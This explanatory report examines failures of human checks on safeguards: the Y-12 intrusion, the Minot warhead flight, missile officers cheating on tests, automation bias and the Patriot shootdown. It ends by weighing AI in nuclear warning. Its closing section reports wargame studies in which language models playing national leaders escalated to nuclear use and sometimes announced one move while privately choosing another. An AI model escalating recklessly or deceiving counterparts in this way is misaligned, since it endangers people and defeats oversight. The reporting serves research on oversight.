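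The record can't show how reliable these safeguards were, because it contains only alarms that somebody caught. If one had ended in nuclear war, there might have been no Senate report or declassified memo about it. The eight main alarms described here, from Greenland in 1960 to Norway in 1995, are also too few to measure reliability. Even if each had a one in ten chance of ending in a launch, there would have been a 43% chance that none of them did.

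Secrecy makes the known record even smaller. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until 2012, false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for decades, and much less has come out about Soviet alarms. If more alarms that people caught came to light, they would be evidence that the safeguards worked, but also that they were needed more often than the known record shows.

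## How have alarms and guards failed at nuclear weapons sites?

In July 2012, three peace activists set off alarms as they broke into Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, but the guards responded slowly and badly. Frequent false alarms had made them likely to dismiss a real intrusion, unlike the warning crews of the Cold War, who had rightly dismissed false attacks. Human checks have also failed where sensors played no part. In 2007, Air Force crews unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and in 2014 the Air Force found that missile officers had cheated on their tests.

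### Detect, assess, delay, respond

When a sensor sets off an alarm, somebody has to assess it, usually with a camera, to see whether the cause is a person or a deer. If it is an intruder, guards have to stop him. Fences and walls slow him down, which leaves time for both the assessment and the guards' response.

Machines already do most of the detecting, but people decide whether an alarm is real, send out the guards and use force. A person is therefore involved in any action that could hurt somebody.

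Even a good sensor may not help if operators take too long to assess its alarms. Suppose barriers will hold an intruder for ten minutes after the first alarm and guards need four minutes to arrive. The operator then has six minutes to decide that the alarm is real. If nobody looks at the camera for eight minutes, the guards will arrive too late.

### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 holds most of the country's bomb-grade uranium, but no complete weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July, the activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the uranium storage building. They splashed blood on it, painted slogans and hammered on the wall, but did not get inside.

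The alarm system received every alarm, according to a government spokesman quoted by Schneider (2014), in *At Oak Ridge*. The failures came afterwards, as the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes:

- A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months.
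- An officer in the building used a different camera, against the rules. It showed the intruders, but he didn't notice them.
- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers.
- The first officer to drive up took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the intruders only when they came over to surrender. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them take things out of their backpacks.

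A supervisor then arrived and took control.

### Why the guards did not look

Seven weeks after the break-in, Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general, told a House hearing that the guards had become somewhat "numb" to false alarms from squirrels and other animals (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

Y-12 had recently made the problem worse. In May 2012 it finished switching to Argus, a more sensitive alarm system, but kept the old sensors and wiring to save money. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). (A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as wildlife or weather.) Between May 2012 and July 2014, false and nuisance alarms averaged more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled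 each month. Break-ins were so rare that hardly any of the other alarms can have come from intruders, so a guard who assumed every alarm was harmless would almost always have been right.

The new display was also harder to use. B&W Y-12, which ran the plant, said the operator on duty that night was still adjusting to it and that nobody had updated the instructions for responding to alarms. The company had a motive to blame the equipment, because the government was threatening to end its contract.

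But the 2015 audit supports part of its account. Before the switch, staff had listed almost 200 problems with the system, 36 of them critical. Managers postponed the repairs until the system was running, and security officials were asked not to raise the problems at daily meetings. The project finished about $20 million under budget.

Guards don't always ignore frequent nuisance alarms. At the same hearing, Representative Cory Gardner described a visit to a missile base in his region, where tumbleweeds set off alarms several times a day and the crew checked each one. However, the crew may have been more careful than usual because a congressman was visiting.

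### Guards covering for cameras, cameras covering for guards

When equipment failed at Y-12, managers could send an officer to look instead. This was meant to be temporary, but it made repairs seem less urgent. Unlike Pantex, the weapons plant in Texas, Y-12 didn't classify its cameras as critical, so their repairs could wait. An inspector's team later found that one of Y-12's two broken cameras could have been fixed by resetting a tripped switch.

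Meanwhile, NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that owns Y-12, told the plant to plan for a smaller security budget, citing new technology as one reason. The guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside the site, reduced other patrols and planned to cut 70 jobs. Managers were therefore relying on equipment to make up for having fewer guards while still using guards to compensate for broken equipment.

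At Y-12, the sensors and guards weakened each other. The sensors' constant nuisance alarms made the guards less attentive, and the guards' presence made it easier to leave cameras broken. Two safeguards that interact like this can be much less reliable together than their separate test results suggest.

In May 2012, a federal review found that Y-12 had a high probability of detecting intruders, but the review covered only the alarm system. Two months later, the alarms detected intruders, but the guards failed to respond properly.

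Responsibility was also split between two companies: B&W Y-12 looked after the cameras and sensors, and WSI Oak Ridge employed the guards. The government relied heavily on the companies' assessments of their own work, and federal officials at the sites described their approach as "eyes on, hands off". As in the American poultry plants, the government had handed work to companies without collecting good independent evidence of how well they did it.

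### What changed afterwards

Y-12 repaired the broken cameras within days. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports that by the following May, the site had replaced all the cameras along its high-security perimeter, set a 24-hour standard for critical repairs, and added patrols and alarm staff. B&W Y-12 took over the guard force, and the government ended WSI's contract.

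The plant also reported far fewer false and nuisance alarms, but the later audit shows they remained common until at least July 2014. NNSA was still replacing the worst sensors. A review by the site estimated that a full upgrade would cost about $300 million, although NNSA said it did not know the true cost.

Changing people's behaviour was harder than repairing cameras. A month after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of an upcoming security test in a patrol vehicle. In *Nuclear Security*, Friedman (2013) told Congress that the guards due to take the test had received the questions and answers. The guards denied intending to cheat, which he found hard to believe. In June 2013, a driver without permission to enter said guards had waved her through the main entrance. Officials confirmed that security staff had not followed procedure.

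Earlier improvements had not lasted either. Federal inspectors found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008, and NNSA corrected them the next year, but the inspectors' chief believed that conditions then worsened again. At a follow-up hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2013), Representative Diana DeGette complained that oversight became stricter after every incident, but officials relaxed it after a few quiet years.

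After the break-in, the Energy Secretary asked three outside experts for advice. POGO's *Experts*, a watchdog group's summary of that advice, reports that two favoured making the guards federal employees. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, thought this would give a clearer chain of command. Richard Meserve, a former nuclear regulator, agreed that it could help but concluded that the cost and disruption were probably not justified. The change would not have fixed the sensors, and government employees can skip checks too, as happened in the Air Force.

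### Six missiles that nobody checked

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were preparing 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles hung on two racks, called pylons, and none was supposed to carry a warhead. Staff had replaced one pylon in the plan with another, but the documents crews used for their daily work still listed the original, whose six missiles still had their nuclear warheads.

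Several checks should have caught the mistake. The table combines the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007) with the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers.

| Who should have checked | What they did |
|---|---|
| The crew opening the storage building | Did not examine all the pylons |
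| The crew towing the missiles | Began hooking up the trailer during the first inspection and did not check the payload |
| The munitions control centre | Did not consult a database that would have revealed the error |
| The crew chief at the aircraft | Accepted the missiles without the required check |
| The bomber's navigator | Spot-checked only the other pylon |

The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew to Louisiana the next morning. The missiles sat unnoticed there for another nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. A Barksdale crew then followed the correct procedure and found the warheads.

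Major General Richard Newton, who presented the Air Force's findings, insisted that the weapons had always been secure. But he also said that the Barksdale crew "established appropriate security" after discovering them, which suggests that the earlier protection was inadequate for nuclear weapons.

Four independent checks that each missed one error in ten would together miss only one in 10,000. The checks at Minot were not independent, because everyone thought the missiles were unarmed. That belief made each check seem unnecessary, so a fifth person who shared it might not have helped much.

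Newton called the flight an isolated incident and blamed a lack of attention to detail, but the Defense Science Board found a longer decline. The first inspection alone should take about 45 minutes, so crews had begun overlapping tasks to save time. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it still required this for land-based missile warheads.

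The Board's explanation is more convincing, because its members also talked to other crews and found widespread confusion about the rules. Some crew members thought "verify" did not mean physically looking at the payload. Inspectors had not noticed the shortcuts.

An automatic lock might have helped at Minot. If the trailer had stayed locked until a computer matched each serial number against the database, the crew could not have skipped the check. But if the computer had used the crew's daily work documents instead, it would have released the armed missiles, because those documents listed the wrong pylon.

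### Missile officers who shared the answers

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly knowledge tests. *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force* (Raatz, 2014) gives the pass mark as 90%. Published counts of those involved vary, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reports that investigators substantiated misconduct allegations against 79 officers. Some had cheated, and others had known about it but not reported it.

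Four officers were at the centre of the exchanges, according to PBS's *Four librarians core nuclear cheating ring*. They sent some answers by text message, including a photograph of a classified answer. Investigators also found evidence that instructors in California had led trainees to expect help on tests at their first base. The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, and the commander of the base's missile wing resigned.

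The Air Force discovered the cheating by chance when agents investigating alleged drug activity found test material on officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). The inquiry eventually implicated about half the launch officers at the base.

The cheating meant that the Air Force could not rely on these officers' scores as evidence that they knew their jobs, though it does not prove that they would have mishandled a launch order. The leaked test at Y-12 created the same problem for guards. Anyone comparing a machine with trained staff needs a fair measure of how the staff perform, and official test results may be inflated.

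### Could software filter the alarms?

Software could compare each alarm with camera images and suppress alarms that appear to come from animals or weather. Guards would have fewer nuisance alarms to check, but the software might also suppress an alarm caused by a real intrusion.

Suppose that a site has 10,000 nuisance alarms a year, or about 27 a day, and that its weary guards properly assess only 70% of alarms. They would then recognise about 70% of intrusions that set off an alarm. Now suppose that software removes 90% of the nuisance alarms but also suppresses 2% of real intrusions. With about three nuisance alarms left each day, the guards might assess 90% of the alarms they receive. They would recognise:

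0.98 × 0.90 = about 88% of intrusions

In this example, the filter would still be worthwhile if it suppressed up to one in five intrusions. But if the guards were already assessing 90% of alarms, and fewer alarms did not make them more attentive, the filter would reduce the share of intrusions they recognised from 90% to 88%. A site therefore needs to measure both the software's accuracy and how its guards respond with and without the filter.

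A guard who ignores one alarm may respond to the next as the intruder moves further in. But software that filters out alarms could mistake a person for an animal at every sensor, and the guards would not know there was anything to check. Showing doubtful alarms at a lower priority would be safer than hiding them, though it would save less work. Replacing faulty sensors, as NNSA has done at Y-12, reduces nuisance alarms without using software to decide which ones matter.

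Other machines can do some of the patrolling or response. In 2010, NNSA introduced a self-driving patrol robot at its Nevada site, with a remote operator to assess what it found. A gun fired by remote control would also keep a person in control and the guard out of danger. But a guard working remotely depends entirely on cameras. At Y-12, one camera was broken and an officer overlooked the intruders on another.

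If a gun fired automatically, a false alarm would do far more harm than sending a guard out to find a deer. Even a correct detection could lead to a needless death. Friedman told Congress that some of Y-12's marksmen said they might have shot the activists with a clear view. An automatic gun that treated everyone inside the fence as an attacker could have killed one of them, an 82-year-old nun carrying a Bible.

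## Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

People often miss a machine's mistakes, even when they are experts and checking is their job. They do better when they can compare its output with evidence from another source, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980 when direct sensor feeds contradicted NORAD's displays. Adding a human check therefore guarantees little unless the person has the time, information and authority to disagree with the machine.

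### Believing the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An inspector might condemn a healthy chicken because a camera flagged it, or pass a diseased one because the camera didn't.

Experience makes people less likely to accept a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real product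 would mislead radiologists.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

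Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew almost nothing about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But participants got only 53% of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. The study also counted changed answers the same way whether the advice was right or wrong.

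In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analyzed good and bad advice separately. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't establish that. The test was also an exercise in which no lives depended on the answers.

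Experiments with chatbots suggest that fluent advice is hard to resist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared assistants that were always right, right half the time or always wrong. It concluded that even consistently false advice may sway people who don't promptly learn the right answers. This may apply to food inspectors, who rarely learn that a chicken they passed was diseased.

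*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped admitting that they didn't know. With nothing at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them override the AI more often. In nuclear warning, "I don't know" can be the most useful answer, because it leaves time to check another sensor.

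Even attentive people will miss a fault if their check can't reveal it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a test, and sometimes contained a defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

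### Rare faults, long watches and constant alarms

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In the first experiment on this effect, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell images with a target from images without one did not reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they wanted was not significantly smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than among novices. Baggage screeners also search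 less thoroughly, looking at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. If one bag in 100 contains a weapon, a vague shape is probably harmless, and someone trying to make the fewest errors should ignore it. But it does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in meat inspection. The average effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the studies used targets that appeared less than 1% of the time.

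On American poultry lines, plant workers remove most faulty birds first, so perhaps fewer than one in 1,000 of the birds that reach the government inspector has a visible fault. A good camera would remove more. The better this first check works, the rarer the remaining faults become and the larger the share of them the inspector is likely to miss. As at Y-12, testing the two checks separately would not show how well they work together.

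Long watches are also difficult because attention fades while nothing happens. Researchers call this kind of sustained watching vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A chicken that passes in a third of a second is more like the brief signal, since the inspector can't look again.

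People find it easier to stop watching a machine when it is reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another checked the AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

People also stop checking when alarms are unreliable. This alarm fatigue made Y-12's guards slow to believe that an intrusion was real, and it could easily happen beside a slaughter line. If only one carcass in 1,000 were contaminated, more than 98% of the Danish pig camera's flags would be false, and a worker might start to ignore them all. The same worker might also trust the camera whenever it flagged nothing, and so miss most of the contamination.

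### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people still have to supervise it and handle the cases it can't. Those are the hardest cases, and people now have less practice at the work. They may also have to judge a machine that their employer bought because it did the job better than they did.

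Studies conflict on whether doctors lose skill after using AI to look for growths in the bowel. An earlier Polish study found that doctors became worse at unaided examinations after AI was introduced. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and found no loss of skill. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance.

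The Norwegian result is reassuring for tools that point things out to a busy expert. But the doctors still did every examination themselves, so they kept practising. Bainbridge's worry applies more strongly to an inspector who stops examining ordinary carcasses, or a warning officer who stops handling ordinary launches.

### Are people and AI better together?

People usually do better with AI's help than on their own, but together they often do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly on older kinds of AI. Its update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

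The table gives the average difference in performance. A value of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was 73% accurate by itself. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was again 73% accurate by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better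 at telling when the AI is wrong.

If that is right, human checking will tend to help less as machines improve. The later analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both made the same decision, but fewer than a tenth of its measurements included the AI working alone, and results varied widely. The experiments also measured ordinary performance, so they are little help in judging the value of a person who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a rare disaster.

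At the Danish slaughterhouse, letting inspectors dismiss the camera's flags would probably throw away some of the gain from using both.

### One minute to decide

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot's crew decided to launch, so the system had a human in the loop.

The system's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official British inquiry, the computer's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The criteria were so broad that the Tornado met them when the pilot began to descend. The display then showed the system's crew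 a missile coming directly at them.

The crew electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had failed, most likely through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The computer was already treating a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check added little.

They had few other ways to find out. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

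The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that the army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising threats in general rather than spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed very dangerous to a crew who thought a missile was about to hit them.

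US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Caplin's explanation is better because, although a more sceptical crew might have held fire, the army had given this one a badly programmed computer, little outside information and training that discouraged doubt.

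The Register (2004) reported that a second Patriot shootdown killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he returned to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to the practice of defaulting to automated settings.

Teaching crews to distrust computers wouldn't solve the problem. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer under extreme stress.

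### Can human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents that relied on human oversight and found little evidence that people could do what the policies asked. People follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Explaining how an algorithm works can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

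Green also claims that requiring a human check makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use and shifts blame for its errors onto the people using it. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency that can't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it.

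In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they treat this as a reason to design it properly and to judge it by whether it reduces harm. They also point out that oversight can happen outside the moment of decision. For example, someone can study weeks of results and have a faulty system retrained, even if no one could have caught each error in time.

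According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an individual overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. The Patriot crew had the power to change the outcome and, as far as anyone knows, intended to do the job properly, but they had very little information.

Green is right about policies that merely require a person to be present. But much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the person checking can't yet know the answer. NORAD's officers could look at another sensor. Their success shows that people can catch serious errors when they have something to check against, though it doesn't refute Green. He sees promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He doubts that training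 alone is enough, because it reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

### What the person checking needs

The experiments and accidents suggest five conditions for effective oversight:

- enough time to examine the case, not just the machine's conclusion
- information that doesn't come through the machine
- regular practice on planted errors, with feedback on which ones the person missed
- authority to refuse the machine's advice, or to say "I don't know", without being punished for it
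- a workload that leaves room to think

The evidence for planted errors is the weakest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting test cases in mammography did not improve detection compared with having two people screen the images. Planted errors are still worth using because they measure how many mistakes a person catches. Supervisors would have to keep them secret, which did not happen with the tests at Y-12 and Malmstrom.

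An inspector facing three or four chickens a second has too much work and too little time to look at each bird, read a camera's result on a screen and decide whether to trust it. Telling the inspector to supervise the camera as well would mostly shift the blame for its mistakes onto the inspector.

A camera that diverted suspect birds to a side table would give the inspector a job that a person can do. If 12,000 birds an hour passed the camera, one in 1,000 had a fault, and the camera had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it would divert about 11 faulty birds and 240 sound ones an hour. The inspector would get one every 14 seconds and could turn it over, feel it and cut it open, which are checks that don't depend on the camera. Faults would also be more common, at about 4% of the birds on the table compared with 0.1% on the line.

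American law would still require an inspector to examine the birds that the camera let through, and checking a small random sample would be a poor substitute for this. If the camera stopped detecting faults altogether and the inspector sampled 120 of those birds an hour, the sample would include a faulty bird only about once every eight hours. Sending a few birds with known faults past the camera every hour would reveal the failure much sooner.

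An officer with a few minutes to judge a nuclear warning is in a better position. In November 1979, officers took about a minute to see that the sensors were detecting nothing. That is enough time to compare a few sources if the feeds are already on separate screens, but not to work out how an AI reached its conclusion. Therefore, at least one feed has to bypass the AI. The officer should also record a first judgement before seeing the AI's.

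The rarity of attacks affects this officer differently. Someone who has seen only false alarms will tend to assume that the next alarm is false too, which is the safer mistake when submarines can still retaliate. A crisis or a confident warning from an AI would make the officer more likely to believe the alarm.

Software that handled every routine warning event would save a lot of work, but officers would then judge only the strangest ones, with little recent experience. To stay in practice, they could keep judging some routine launches themselves and train on planted false attacks. Those exercises would have to run on a separate system to avoid a repeat of November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on live US warning displays as a real Soviet attack.

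The procedure should also let an officer report that the evidence is inconclusive, while bomber crews start their engines and everyone waits for the radar. In October 1979, the duty officer had to break procedure to wait.

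## What is the case for automating nuclear warning and launch?

The case for AI is strongest in nuclear warning, where software might rule out false alarms faster and leave the President more time to think. Letting a machine launch weapons is much harder to defend. The few supporters of automated launch argue that a machine could retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Experiments also suggest that an automated threat might frighten an opponent more than a threat made by a leader, which could tempt an aggressive government to automate launch.

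### Where AI is in use now

Computers have sorted nuclear warning data since the Cold War. By the 1970s, American satellites were using automatic pattern recognition to pick out a missile's heat from the background. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated. Newer AI learns from examples, as does the software behind the slaughterhouse cameras.

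This kind of AI is still little used in American nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear progress they cite is in protecting command networks from cyberattack.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) surveys what AI might do at each stage of nuclear command. Much of the work in this table is for missile defence or military networks in general and could later spread to nuclear systems.

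| Function | American work so far | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Research on telling missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight | The software dismisses a real attack or accepts a false one |
| Decision support | US Strategic Command is exploring AI to speed up human decisions | Leaders short of time treat a suggestion as an answer |
| Communications | Research on software that defends networks by itself | Automatic rerouting cuts out someone who should be consulted |
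| Launch | None announced, and US policy requires a human in the loop | Weapons launch on a false warning |

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that integration was under way without adequate safeguards. The two disagree less than they seem to, because whether AI is being integrated depends largely on what counts as a nuclear system. A program that analyzes satellite images for intelligence agencies may affect what a president is told in a crisis without being part of nuclear command. Shanahan considers this indirect use almost certain and worries that leaders may not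 know that AI has influenced their information.

Outsiders know less about Russia and China. Shanahan's finding covered both, and Hays treats more advanced AI in their nuclear command as a future development that Washington should expect. Russia may still operate Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, but Perimeter follows fixed rules and predates modern AI.

### Better warning and more time

Sunlight and a falling rocket body have both caused false alarms in warning systems. Software trained on years of satellite and radar recordings might recognise such things immediately. It could also combine data from many sensors faster than officers can.

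The gain could be large. In the earlier example of one serious false alarm a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack, only about 0.1% of alarms were real. Suppose that AI removed 99% of the false alarms and the system still detected 99% of attacks. The chance that an alarm was real would then be:

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01) = about 9%

Most alarms would still be false, but one would come every century instead of every year.

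Speed matters too, because the President may have less than ten minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment from five minutes to two, he would have three more minutes to wait for another sensor or call Moscow. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) adds that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less time to respond, which makes faster assessment more valuable. It also notes that AI helps less against a country with a small arsenal, because there is less data to sort.

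One objection is that there are no real attacks to learn from. Developers can measure how many false alarms a program removes, but they need simulations to find out whether it would dismiss a real attack, and simulations contain only the attacks that somebody thought of.

Poor data has misled a nuclear power before. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

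An enemy would also try to fool the software, a problem meat inspectors don't have with carcasses. Hays warns that an adversary could corrupt the training data or manipulate the sensor feeds that allies share. In wargames that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, many players who had found a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command used the hack. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had such a hack launched a nuclear attack.

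Finally, AI may give one leader more time while leaving the other with less. Shanahan is especially worried about AI that can find submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that expects to lose its hidden missiles has a reason to fire them at the first warning. Software that only detects launches doesn't threaten anyone's submarines, but a rival may be unable to tell what else the AI is doing. Shanahan thinks even the belief that a country was automating its nuclear command could be destabilising.

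These are good reasons not to let AI suppress warnings or replace the direct sensor feeds, but weaker reasons not to add a program that tells officers an alarm may have been caused by sunlight, since the officers can then check this themselves.

### What happens when language models play president?

Hays suggests that AI could also advise leaders by predicting an enemy's reactions and pointing out options they had missed. Large language models are an obvious candidate for this work, and researchers have tested them by having them play national leaders in a crisis.

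Early results were worrying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, though nuclear strikes were rare. In another 2024 study, models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China.

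In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and nuclear-level moves had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen.

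At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened a full-scale strike in 76%. The table shows how often each model escalated this far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a full-scale strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
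| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how reckless GPT-5.2 was. Both times it reached all-out war, it had chosen a lesser step that the accident rule then escalated. Gemini chose all-out war once.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. Even so, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it far more restrained than it turned out to be.

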